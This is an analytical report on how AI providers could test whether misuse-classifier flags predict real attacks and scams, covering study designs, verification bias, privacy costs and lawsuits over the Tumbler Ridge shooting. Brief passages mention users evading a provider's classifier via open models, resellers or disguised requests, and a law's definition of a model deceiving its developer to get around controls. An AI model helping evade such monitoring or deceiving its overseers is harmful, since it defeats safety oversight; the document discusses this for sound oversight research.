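Even a perfect count of AI-assisted attacks might not match one provider's flags. Martin reports that the NCSC attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software combined with either cheap open models or access to AI models bought from illegal resellers. An attacker who runs an open model privately produces no flags at any provider. A reseller may send hundreds of customers' requests through a few accounts, so a count of flagged accounts would be too low. If attackers left a provider for open models in September, its hacking flags would have fallen just as attacks surged. A provider that sees intrusions rise while its own hacking flags stay flat should check whether attackers have moved elsewhere or learned to get past its classifier.

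## How could a provider test whether the flags predict serious incidents?

A provider could record flags without acting on them, follow the accounts for at least a year, and check whether flagged accounts are involved in serious incidents more often than equally active accounts without flags. A large provider probably has enough scam accounts to do this well for scams. It would have far fewer violent attacks to study, so it might find that flags are more common on attackers' accounts but be unable to estimate what share of attackers get flagged.

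No provider appears to have published a study like this. Outsiders can't do one on their own because, as OpenAI's alignment blog explains, user conversations are private and AI companies usually can't share them. OpenAI uses recent conversations to predict how often a new model will misbehave, but that doesn't show which users will. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses that involve AI. Rijo reports that OpenAI's first Community Safety Report will cover how effective the company's safeguards are, so it could include a follow-up study.

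### Six decisions to make before looking at the data

The closest model is Yorio and Moore's mining study, which compared lesser events in one year with deaths in the next. A provider that wanted to do the same would have to settle six things, in this order:

1. **The outcome.** Define a serious incident and list the sources that will reveal one.
2. **The score.** Freeze the classifier, the threshold and the rule for combining several flags.
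3. **The accounts and dates.** For example, count each account's flags from January to March 2027 and its incidents from April 2027 to March 2028.
4. **The follow-up.** Keep every account in the study, including those that users delete or the provider closes.
5. **The baseline.** Predict incidents from usage and account age alone, then see how much the flags add.
6. **The retest.** Repeat everything a year later without changing the score.

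Legal definitions don't help much in deciding which outcomes the flags should predict. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a "serious incident" in the European Union's AI Act is mainly one in which harm has already happened, such as a death or serious damage to property. That would leave out plots that the police stop. California's law on frontier AI includes some events that come before harm, but it covers stolen models, catastrophes, and models that deceive or escape their developers, so a stabbing at a school probably wouldn't count.

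A study could instead count any death, serious injury or loss above $100,000 that a court or police force links to the user, plus any plot for which the police find physical preparations. Other definitions are just as defensible. Under this one, the Florida man who told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend would count only if officers had found physical preparations as well as his messages.

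The sources need to include court records, news reports and victims' complaints as well as the provider's own investigations. Yan and colleagues (2025), whom Sidhu and colleagues cite, found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. Those were operational incidents that nobody was necessarily trying to hide, whereas attackers usually try to hide what they do.

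Freezing the score matters because a provider that tries 50 thresholds on 20 incidents will probably find one that looks predictive by chance. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) likewise states that its statistical guarantees hold only if researchers fix both the detector and the sampling rule before they see any results.

The follow-up has to be long, because a study that stopped six months after the ban would have recorded the Tumbler Ridge attacker as harmless. Where possible, the provider should also link accounts that belong to the same person. Otherwise, an attack planned on a second account will seem to have come without warning.

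The baseline matters because busy accounts collect more flags, just as large mines have more accidents. Mines that went on to have a death averaged about ten times as many injuries with lost or restricted days the year before as other mines, but only about twice as many per hour worked. For accounts, a model that allows for usage is:

log odds of a serious incident = B₀ + B₁ × log(exchanges) + B₂ × account age + B₃ × flags

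If B₃ is close to zero, the flags add little predictive information beyond usage and account age. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten incidents for each term in such a model, so a provider with 20 incidents should combine usage and account age into a single baseline risk.

The retest guards against relying on a relationship between flags and incidents that held for only one year. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every medical prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and measurements all change. Chatbots and the ways people use them change faster than hospitals do, so the relationship between flags and incidents may expire sooner.

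### Checking accounts below the threshold

A provider mostly learns whether an account was involved in a serious incident when its staff read the account, and they mostly read accounts with high scores. Checking outcomes mainly for high-scoring accounts causes an error called verification bias.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate verification bias with an invented cancer-screening programme for 500 people. Most patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, but few of the others do.

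| Scan | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Estimated total with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But 5 of the 40 patients biopsied after normal scans had cancer, which suggests about 50 cancers among all 400 patients with normal scans. With an estimated 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans, the corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

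The correction assumes that the 40 patients were typical of the 400. Doctors may have chosen them because they had other symptoms, and then the estimate of 50 would be too high. A provider can avoid this problem by choosing at random which low-scoring accounts to check. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, recommend this design for software that searches medical records for rare outcomes. Staff review every patient whom the software picks out, plus a random sample of the rest. Each case in the sample then stands for several that nobody reviewed:

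estimated total = sum, over the confirmed cases, of 1 / (probability that the audit would select that case)

Accounts don't all need the same probability of being audited. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts with sub-threshold flags. It audits 1,000 of the 10,000 with the highest scores and 2,000 of the other 90,000. Each dangerous account confirmed in the top group then represents 10 accounts, and each one confirmed in the larger group represents 45. If the audit confirms two in the top group and one in the larger group, the estimate is 2 × 10 + 1 × 45 = 65 dangerous accounts. Applying the overall rate of three in 3,000 to all 100,000 accounts would give 100, which is too high because the provider audited a larger share of the riskiest accounts.

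*Don't Match the Noise* (2026) warns that very small selection probabilities make such estimates unstable. If the provider also audited 990 of its 9.9 million unflagged accounts, finding one confirmed case instead of none would raise the estimate by 10,000.

Auditors shouldn't know whether the user was later involved in a serious incident. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which covers checking AI-assigned labels, gives the example of deciding whether a job is remote. A reader who can see the salary may be inclined to label well-paid jobs remote. Similarly, an auditor who knows that a user was later arrested will see threats in messages that another auditor would attribute to a bad mood.

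Staff should also check every account with equal care. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a test looks better than it is when doctors check positive results with a stronger method and negative results with a weaker one. A provider would make this mistake if it investigated flagged accounts for days but checked other accounts only by searching the news for the users' names.

### An audit that finds nothing

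Suppose the provider audits a simple random sample of 3,000 of the 100,000 flagged accounts and confirms none as dangerous. If 100 of the 100,000 were dangerous, each would have a 97% chance of being left out of the sample, and the chance that all 100 were left out would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The provider can therefore be about 95% confident that no more than roughly 100 flagged accounts are dangerous, which isn't very reassuring. A shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the proportion of dangerous accounts at about 3/n after n checks that find none.

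In the earlier example of 10 million accounts, 12 of the 100,000 flagged accounts were dangerous. An audit of 3,000 flagged accounts would miss all 12 about 69% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the provider would have to audit about 22,000, which would take two people about a year at ten minutes per account. Auditing would not work for accounts without flags. Even if an audit of 3,000 of the 9.9 million found no dangerous accounts, there could still be nearly 10,000, although the example has only eight.

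Finding only a handful of missed cases also leaves the sensitivity estimate imprecise. If the 40 biopsies in Cronin and Vickers' example had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, and if they had found one, 87%. In their simulations of a screening study with 5,000 people, of whom 10% had the definitive test, the corrected results were about as imprecise as those from a study of 100 people who all had the test.

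Tang and colleagues assume that reviewers can always find the truth in a medical chart, which is fairly reasonable when the question is whether a patient's breast cancer came back. But reviewers can't tell from a chat history whether its author will later attack someone. An audit of conversations therefore estimates how many accounts a careful reader would find alarming. That is useful for scams, where the conversations often contain the crime, but for violence it only gives a better judgement of the user's intentions than the classifier's.

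### When successful action makes the flags look useless

Intervention also hides whether the flags were right, because it can prevent the incidents they predicted. Suppose 20 users will cause a serious incident unless someone stops them, and 12 of them have flags. If the provider closes those 12 accounts and nine of the users give up, nobody learns what those nine had planned.

| | Incidents by flagged users | Incidents by other users | Apparent sensitivity |
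|---|---|---|---|
| Provider does nothing | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Provider's action stops nine | 3 | 8 | 27% |

A researcher who counted only the 11 remaining incidents would conclude that the flags missed nearly three-quarters of offenders. The flags' apparent sensitivity falls as the provider prevents more incidents, and it would be zero if the provider stopped all 12.

The same problem occurs in medicine. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and drugs and the patient's blood pressure stays high enough, the warning is recorded as a false alarm. The models that lead to the most successful treatment could therefore have the lowest measured accuracy.

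Acting on a prediction can also make a bad predictor look good. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital denies a form of life support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Some patients who might have lived die, and their deaths seem to confirm the prediction. A study that counted any arrest as a serious incident could have a similar error. If a flag led to a referral, and officers then visited the user and arrested them over something unrelated, the flag would count as a correct prediction.

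Good accuracy after a provider starts acting on flags isn't reassuring. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that if a model's predicted risks match outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, the model has changed nothing. Similarly, if one in 8,300 flagged accounts leads to an incident both before and after the provider starts reviewing them, the reviews probably aren't preventing anything.

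Retraining a classifier on the new records would make the problem worse. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) explains that a refitted model estimates the risk that remains after people have acted on the old model's predictions. In the example, nine of the 12 flagged offenders would enter the training data as harmless users, and the new classifier would learn not to flag similar users.

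### Flags that trigger no action

The simplest remedy is to record flags that nobody sees until the study ends. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at a children's hospital, where a model predicted how long each patient would stay. For six months and 1,052 admissions, the hospital stored the predictions without showing them to doctors, so the predictions couldn't affect when anyone went home. It then compared them with the actual stays.

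Sub-threshold flags suit this design because a provider that ignores them today can keep ignoring them for another year without taking anything away from anyone. It can keep its existing thresholds for bans and referrals. It could even run a silent trial retrospectively by scoring stored conversations from 2025 with a classifier built in 2026, since nobody could have acted on flags that didn't exist yet.

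Neither version removes the problem completely. Some users with weak flags will later cross the threshold for a ban, and the provider won't find out what they would have done otherwise. A researcher might also open the silent records early and find a detailed plan for a murder. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that even hospitals have no formal guidance on silent trials, so a provider would need its own written rule for when to break the silence.

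A silent trial tests whether flags predict incidents but not whether acting on them helps. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) points out that the number of correct warnings is only the maximum number of bad outcomes that acting on them could prevent. For example, a system that flags 12 future offenders, of whom losing an account would deter three, prevents less than a system that flags eight, of whom it would deter six.

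A provider could measure the effect of acting on flags with a randomized trial, as Balcarcel and colleagues suggest for intensive care. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* would place such a trial after a silent one. The provider could choose half of the 100,000 flagged accounts at random for an extra review and leave the rest as they are. Each half would contain about six future offenders. If reviews stop three-quarters of them, the provider should expect six incidents in the unreviewed half and one or two in the reviewed half. A split at least as uneven as six to one would happen about one time in eight even if reviews had no effect, so the trial probably wouldn't produce convincing evidence for even a very effective review.

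### Comparing accounts just above and just below a threshold

Thresholds that are already in use offer another way to measure the effect of acting. If a provider closes accounts that score 0.80 or more, an account with 0.81 and one with 0.79 are probably very similar, apart from what the provider did to them. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. With c for the threshold, the effect is:

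effect of acting = incident rate just above c − incident rate just below c

Suppose there are 20,000 accounts in a narrow band on each side of the threshold. Over the next six months, victims report 60 of the users just below the threshold as scammers, and 24 of those just above it. The rate drops from 0.30% to 0.12%, so closing accounts appears to prevent about 60% of this harm (95% confidence interval about 36% to 75%). Because risk probably rises with the score, a careful analyst would fit a line on each side and compare their values at the threshold.

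The comparison fails if users know the threshold and can stay just under it. It also needs a source of outcome data that works equally well on both sides of the threshold. A closed account can't produce any more suspicious messages, so a provider that counted messages would always conclude that closing accounts worked. Victims' complaints avoid this problem if investigators can trace them to users who have left.

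A decision to call the police isn't based on a numerical score, but the provider may be able to use a related method by assigning borderline cases to reviewers at random. If one reviewer escalates 60% of these cases and another escalates 40%, the two groups of users should have been equally dangerous to begin with, so any difference in what they do later reflects the extra escalations.

A provider can also use an estimate of the effect to correct the misleading sensitivity. In the example with 20 offenders, three flagged users caused incidents despite the provider's action. If the action stops 75% of flagged offenders, there must have been about 3 / 0.25 = 12 of them, so the corrected sensitivity is 12 out of 20, or 60%. But the answer depends heavily on the estimate. If the action stops 50%, the corrected sensitivity is 43%, and if it stops 90%, it is 79%. The estimate also applies only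 near the threshold. A ban may deter a half-hearted scammer with a score of 0.81 but not a determined one with a score of 0.99.

### Starting from the incidents

When only 20 accounts in 10 million are dangerous, it makes sense to start with those 20 and work backwards. In a nested case-control study, the provider takes every account linked to a serious incident (the cases) and matches each with several accounts that were open on the date of the incident, were about as old and had sent a similar number of messages (the controls). It then looks up the flags recorded for both groups before that date. The study is "nested" because the cases and controls come from the same population of accounts, which the provider has been following over time.

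Suppose 12 of the 20 cases had a flag, as did ten of 200 matched controls:

| | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 12 | 8 |
| Controls | 10 | 190 |

The odds ratio is (12 / 8) / (10 / 190), or 28.5, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 85 if we ignore the matching. So even 20 incidents could be enough to show that flags are much more common on offenders' accounts. The controls also keep the provider from exaggerating the difference. Flags were 60 times as common among offenders as among all harmless accounts in the example, only 1% of which had one. But 5% of equally active accounts had one, so in a fair comparison flags were 12 times as common among offenders.

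Because the scores are already stored, a provider could easily look them up for all 10 million accounts. The case-control design saves human reading, since staff can read 220 histories in detail but not 10 million. Anyone who reads the histories should not know which accounts are the cases. Adding many more controls would help little, because ten per case already gives about 91% of the precision that an unlimited number would give.

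A provider can also match too closely. If it matched a person who asked about past school shootings with others who did the same, the flags would be equally common in both groups and would seem useless, since the topic is part of what the classifier detects. The provider also still needs as complete a set of cases as possible. If investigators look for a ChatGPT account only when a suspect is known to have used one a lot, the cases will be heavy users with unusually revealing histories.

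Survival models make better use of time. They estimate an account's hazard, meaning its risk of an incident at a given moment if none has happened yet:

hazard at time t = baseline hazard at t × exp(B₁ × flags so far + B₂ × usage so far)

An account that opened in November contributes data only for the months it existed, and a flag counts from the day it appears. If B₁ is 0.7, each additional flag roughly doubles the hazard. The provider can also check how long a flag remains predictive, for example by counting flags from the past month separately from older ones.

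Survival models normally assume that people who drop out of a study have the same later risk as similar people who stay. That is plausible for users who cancel a subscription but plainly wrong for users the provider banned for planning an attack. *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* deals with a comparable problem in medicine, where researchers want to know how a disease would develop without treatment but doctors have already treated the patients at highest risk. A provider could estimate what banned users would have done from users with the same flags who weren't banned, perhaps because reviewers hadn't reached them yet. This wouldn't work for users so alarming that reviewers always ban them, because the provider would have no similar unbanned users to compare them with.

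### Bans as a substitute for attacks

A provider that has 20 serious incidents may have thousands of confirmed bans, so it could test whether flags predict bans instead. *AI as an intervention* recommends something similar for silent trials in hospitals, which can measure a more immediate outcome that correlates with the one doctors care about.

Testing whether flags predict bans can mislead, because the same classifier often produces both. Suppose a novelist's monthly score varies at random around 0.7, the provider records a sub-threshold flag at 0.6, and a score of 0.8 sends the account to a hurried reviewer who closes it. The novelist will get several flags and eventually a ban. The flags will appear to have predicted the ban, even though the score only reached 0.8 by chance.

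Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some researchers made a related mistake when they built models to predict a combined outcome, such as death or admission to intensive care. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* explains that these models give a high risk both to patients who are about to die and to those doctors were already prioritizing for intensive care, so the predictions partly describe the doctors' habits.

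Bans can still be used to test the flags if something other than the classifier led to them. OpenAI found the pro-Russian operation No Bell through a lead from Meta, so flags recorded before that lead arrived would be a fair test. Reports from victims or other users would work too, as would a random audit by reviewers who can't see the scores. Even then, a successful test would show only that flags predict serious rule-breaking. The provider would also have to check that these rule-breakers commit more attacks. Otherwise it might rely on a marker that doesn't capture the danger, as the heart doctors did.

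### Planted campaigns

A provider can create as many test cases as it likes by paying people to act like criminals. In *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues worked with law enforcement and policy experts to write long scenarios for romance scams, identity theft and chief executive impersonation, then tested whether models would help carry them out. A provider could test its flags by having someone act out a similar scenario over six weeks on an ordinary-looking account.

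The provider would learn how many test campaigns set off a flag, on which day, and whether reviewers then dismissed it. If 120 of 200 campaigns set off a flag, the 95% interval for sensitivity would be about 53% to 67%, much narrower than an interval based on a handful of real attacks. The provider could also tell half the testers to avoid detection, to measure how much sensitivity drops when people are careful.

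But the interval describes testers following scripts, and the scripts are based on criminals who have already been caught. An actor also can't reproduce the months in which a lonely or paranoid person drifts towards violence, the kind of trail a provider would most want to detect. Planted campaigns can't measure positive predictive value either, because the testers don't change how many of the other flagged users are dangerous. A poor result would be more informative than a good one, because if flags miss most of the amateurs following a script, they will probably miss professionals.

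### Pooling incidents across providers

If five providers each know of four serious incidents, none of them can learn much alone, but together they have 20. Pooling their records would also help with people who use several chatbots, as the No Bell user did. If a user drew flags at one company and planned an attack with another company's chatbot, the first company would record a false alarm and the second would record an incident with no earlier flags.

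Providers could combine their results without exchanging conversations. Each could run the same case-control study, with the same definition of an incident, and share only the four counts in its table. An analyst would then combine the odds ratios rather than the scores, because a score of 0.6 from one company's classifier isn't necessarily equivalent to 0.6 from another's. With so few cases, some tables will contain a zero, which makes that company's odds ratio zero or infinite. A single model fitted to all the tables, with a separate baseline for each provider, can handle these zeros.

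If flags predict serious incidents well at three providers and badly at two, perhaps because those two have weaker classifiers, a pooled odds ratio would hide the difference and describe none of the five accurately. The providers also have to notice when two of them report the same attacker, which they can't do from totals alone.

### How much 20 incidents can show

If 12 of 20 offenders had flags, the best estimate of sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could be much higher or lower. The Wilson interval, which Tang and colleagues also use, gives the range. With p for the observed share and n for the number of incidents, the 95% interval is:

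(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n)

| Offenders with a flag | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 23% to 88% |
| 12 of 20 | 39% to 78% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% |
| 240 of 400 | 55% to 65% |

With 20 incidents, a provider can't tell whether its flags pick out 39% of offenders or nearly 80%, or whether a new classifier that would have flagged 14 of the 20 is better than the old one. But it can reject the hypothesis that flags are unrelated to attacks, because even 39% is far above the 5% of equally active harmless accounts that had a flag.

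A provider should write down in advance how it will interpret the possible results.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Flags stored before the incidents are several times as common on offenders' accounts as on matched accounts, and this holds in the retest | For the indicator |
| Adding flags to usage and account age puts more future offenders among the 1,000 accounts that staff have time to read | For |
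| The relationship disappears once the model includes usage | Against |
| Flags predict the same classifier's bans but not incidents known from outside sources | Against |
| Most offenders' flags appear within hours of the attack | Against, as an early warning |
| Sensitivity drops after the provider starts acting on flags | Neither, until the provider has estimated the effect of acting |
| The interval includes both no relationship and a strong one | Neither |

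The last result is the most likely one for a provider that studies violent attacks on its own. Suppose the classifier flags 60% of attackers, and the provider learns of four attacks in a year. There is an 18% chance that the classifier flagged at most one of the four attackers, which a manager could easily take as proof that the flags are worthless. A rule against drawing conclusions before the 20th incident would prevent this, but one provider might need five years to get there, and by then it will have replaced the classifier several times. Scams are a better place to start, because a provider could collect hundreds of confirmed cases before the classifier changes.

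## What does tracking the flags cost, and who should see the results?

In the earlier example, a provider would have to keep records on about 100,000 harmless flagged users to follow the 12 dangerous ones. Most of the harmless users broke no rule, and few would know the records existed.

### Keeping and reading harmless conversations

The number of private conversations staff have to read depends on what the provider wants to learn. The table uses the same invented service, with 10 million accounts.

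| Purpose | Accounts a person would read |
|---|---|
| Plot the weekly flag rate | None |
| Compare 20 offenders with 200 similar users | 220 |
| Audit a random sample of flagged accounts | 3,000 |
| Audit enough to have a 95% chance of including a dangerous one | About 22,000 |
| Review every flagged account | 100,000 |

Systems such as Anthropic's Clio can reduce this reading by summarizing groups of conversations. Without opening a chat, an analyst could learn that questions about poisons in fiction had doubled. But these summaries mainly help with the first row, because somebody has to look at an individual user to find out whether that user's flags came before an attack.

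Storage raises a similar problem, because a study that counts flags for three months and incidents for the next year needs records that last at least 15 months. The provider could delete the text and keep only the date, category and score of each flag, but then it couldn't run a newer classifier on the old conversations or check whether a message about poison came from a novel. It could limit the intrusion by keeping the text for a random sample of accounts and only the scores for the rest.

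People already read ChatGPT conversations for other reasons. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real chats and rate the replies. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details first, though it acknowledges that some get through. Safety review is more intrusive because the reviewer has to connect one person's messages over weeks or months.

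In May 2026, four Canadian privacy regulators found that OpenAI had violated federal and provincial privacy laws, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. Their investigation covered how OpenAI collects and uses personal data, not safety flags. At the same time, federal ministers were pressing the company to report more users to the police. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) objects to using Canada's planned online harms law to make companies report risks they find in private chats. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reports that some experts worry about privacy if the threshold for reporting is too low.

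### People who stop asking for help

People frightened by their own violent thoughts may confide in a chatbot because no person will hear about it. They may stop if they learn that the provider keeps a running record of alarming messages. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 harmless flagged users confide for this reason, and one in ten stops. Then 500 people lose a source of help for the sake of a record that covers 12 dangerous users. Some of those 12 will also stop confiding, which makes the flags less useful.

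The size of this effect depends on who users believe sees their conversations, and many may not have thought about it. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analyzing their conversations. If so, users' current openness is poor evidence that they would accept being tracked.

A provider can reply that a flag harms no one if nobody acts on it, and that it could publish the threshold at which it would call the police. But users can't check whether the provider follows that threshold, and a frightened user may not read the policy.

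Letting users choose who hears about a problem is more promising. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* announces a planned feature that would let adults name a trusted contact to be notified when the user may need support. Teenagers have less choice. Since July, parents with linked accounts have been alerted if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). A parent is usually a gentler first contact than the police, but not for a teenager who is afraid of that parent.

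### Errors that fall unevenly

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 90% of the 10 million users write in English and 10% in a language the classifier handles badly. The false-positive rate is 1% for the first group and 4% for the second. Dangerous users are equally common in both groups, and the classifier flags 60% of them.

| | English | Other language |
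|---|---|---|
| Users | 9,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmless users with a flag | 90,000 | 40,000 |
| Dangerous users with a flag | 10.8 | 1.2 |
| Share of flagged users who are dangerous | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 33,000 |

The second group makes up a tenth of users but receives nearly a third of the flags. If reviewers then read more of its accounts, they will find more minor breaches there, which a manager could mistake for proof that the classifier was right.

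A provider can measure this by auditing a random sample from each group. It could then raise the threshold for the second language until its false-positive rate is also 1%, but it would miss more of that group's dangerous users. Better training data could avoid that trade-off, but it would cost money. It is also worth auditing by topic, since novelists, chemistry students and people with paranoid beliefs will draw more flags than people who ask for recipes.

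Mistakes about age cause another kind of uneven treatment. OpenAI estimates whether each user is under 18 and applies stricter rules to those it thinks are. Adults it misclassifies can confirm their age through an outside company, but they have to give up more personal information to correct OpenAI's error.

### When the count becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target, as happened with the injury rate at Texas City. Suppose a building firm pays each member of a ten-person crew a bonus for every month without a recorded injury. A worker who reports a sprained wrist costs nine colleagues their bonus, so workers are under pressure to keep quiet about injuries.

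Flags are harder for an individual to hide because software records them, but the provider controls that software. If politicians or journalists treated a low flag rate as a sign of safety, a provider could lower the rate in several ways without preventing any harm. Users' reactions could also lower it without preventing harm.

| What lowers the count | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| The provider raises the threshold | Old and new flag rates on a fixed set of exchanges |
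| The provider stops recording low scores, or scans fewer accounts | The share of traffic scanned and the lowest score stored |
| Reviewers dismiss borderline cases sooner | Old cases mixed into the queue |
| Users disguise their requests | Planted campaigns |
| Users move to open models | Harm measured outside the service |

Companies can also have a reason to raise the count. OpenAI cites its referrals to the police as evidence that it is disrupting violent plots. If governments judged companies by the number of referrals, a company could look better by sending weaker cases. Since either a high or a low count can be made to look good, a regulator should avoid setting a target for it. The regulator could instead require the provider to measure the flags properly and explain large changes.

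### British Columbia's lawsuit

Lawyers also use flags as evidence of what a company knew. In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco over the Tumbler Ridge attack. The province's main allegation is that OpenAI's review team recommended referring the shooter's account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), that company leaders refused, and that one phone call could have prevented the attack (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI says it had not found credible and imminent planning.

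OpenAI refused the province's request for the attacker's chat history. No court had tested the allegations when the province filed. OpenAI responded with a short statement, expressing sympathy and promising to keep working with governments and the police.

Victims and their families had already filed 37 separate suits by early September, according to OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of these, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). That argument doesn't address whether OpenAI should have called the police. The province chose California because OpenAI made its decision in the United States. No court appears to have ruled on these questions yet.

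British Columbia wants to recover its own costs, including a new school to replace the one where the shooting took place. In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, a commentary written before the province filed, Canadian lawyer Lee (2026) compares this with the province's litigation against opioid manufacturers. Under Canadian law, someone who creates or controls a danger can have a duty to warn the people it foreseeably threatens. But no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company owes that duty when it identifies a threatening user. The province would also have to show that the failure to warn caused the harm, which is difficult when the police already knew the attacker.

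The best-known American precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a case about a psychotherapy patient who told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff and later did. California's Supreme Court held that therapists who determine, or "should determine", that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect anyone they can identify as a likely victim. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 American states that now impose a duty to warn or protect and 17 that permit therapists to warn.

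Lior thinks a narrow version of this duty could apply to AI companies. A therapist has to break a patient's confidence to give a warning, whereas chatbot providers owe their users less confidentiality. But therapists find violence hard to predict even after meeting the patient, and a chatbot user may not name a victim. A warning also doesn't guarantee safety. The doctors treating Tarasoff's killer told the campus police about him before the murder, but the police questioned him and let him go.

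The phrase "should determine" matters most for sub-threshold flags, because a family could argue that a provider with enough flags should have recognized the danger. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father is suing over the death of his son, who had what the complaint describes as a romantic relationship with Google's Gemini chatbot. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, and Google never restricted it. Lior regards the flags as ample warning, and they might be, but judging that requires knowing how many other users drew as many flags and came to no harm. A user who role-played a romance every evening might reach 38 flags without being in danger.

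A California stalking suit similarly relies on an earlier flag. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman alleges that OpenAI once deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for activity related to mass-casualty weapons. She argues that the company therefore knew he was dangerous and should have warned the people named in his chats.

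### Does liability make providers look harder?

A provider can't be blamed for ignoring a flag that it never recorded. Lior warns that a broad duty to warn could therefore encourage companies to avoid monitoring altogether. A company could respond less drastically by deleting weak flags after a week, which few outsiders would notice. That would make it impossible to test whether weak flags predict misuse.

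Lior replies that courts would probably reject wilful blindness now that the potential for serious harm is well known. If the legal test is what a company should have known, deleting the evidence is a poor defence, and a jury may find the deletion more damning than the flags. A company that expects to face that test has a reason to look harder and to write down why it dismissed each serious case.

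Too much liability could also lead to indiscriminate reporting. Suppose a provider expects to pay $100 million each time it ignores a flag and the user later attacks someone. If one flagged user in 8,300 is dangerous, ignoring a flag costs about $12,000 on average. Sending the name to the police might cost $100 in staff time, so the provider would save money by reporting all 100,000 flagged users. Negligence law weakens this incentive because it requires only reasonable care, and it would be hard to argue that reasonable care means reporting someone with a 1 in 8,300 chance of being dangerous.

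Since the attack, OpenAI has loosened its referral criteria and promised regular public reports. This fits the view that legal pressure makes companies examine flags more carefully, but OpenAI was also under pressure from the Canadian government, and outsiders can't see whether any company has started to record less. Liability probably encourages more care with a case that a dozen employees have debated, because emails and witnesses will exist whatever the company deletes. It probably also makes companies more tempted to discard automated flags that nobody has read.

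A law could reduce that temptation by requiring providers to keep basic records of weak flags for a fixed period, while limiting the use of those records in lawsuits. Pilots who report their own mistakes get similar protection from fines. The protection would seriously disadvantage people like Gavalas's father, whose case depends partly on such flags. Lawmakers could limit the protection to flags kept for a study that the provider had registered in advance, and exclude any account that an employee had reviewed.

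### Which events must providers report?

Existing laws on AI incidents mostly require companies to report harm that has already happened, and they don't require companies to tell the police about dangerous users. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main ones. The EU AI Act, for example, defines a serious incident mainly by actual harm. It gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 for other serious incidents.

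The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, mentions near misses but doesn't require a separate report for each one. A company that reports a serious incident is supposed to describe related patterns from its monitoring, which can include data on near misses. The regulator therefore learns about near misses only after a serious incident.

California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, counts as an incident even if it causes no harm. New York's RAISE Act adopted the same definition, though an earlier version tied incidents to much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. These clauses cover near misses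 caused by a model's own behaviour, so they don't apply when a user asks for help with a shooting and the model refuses.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that Tumbler Ridge shows the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The Star's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026) reports that the families' suits ask for a court order that includes mandatory referral protocols. Lee argues that British Columbia could pass a reporting law in a single session, while its lawsuit may take years. The Government of British Columbia (2026) wants national standards with clear reporting thresholds.

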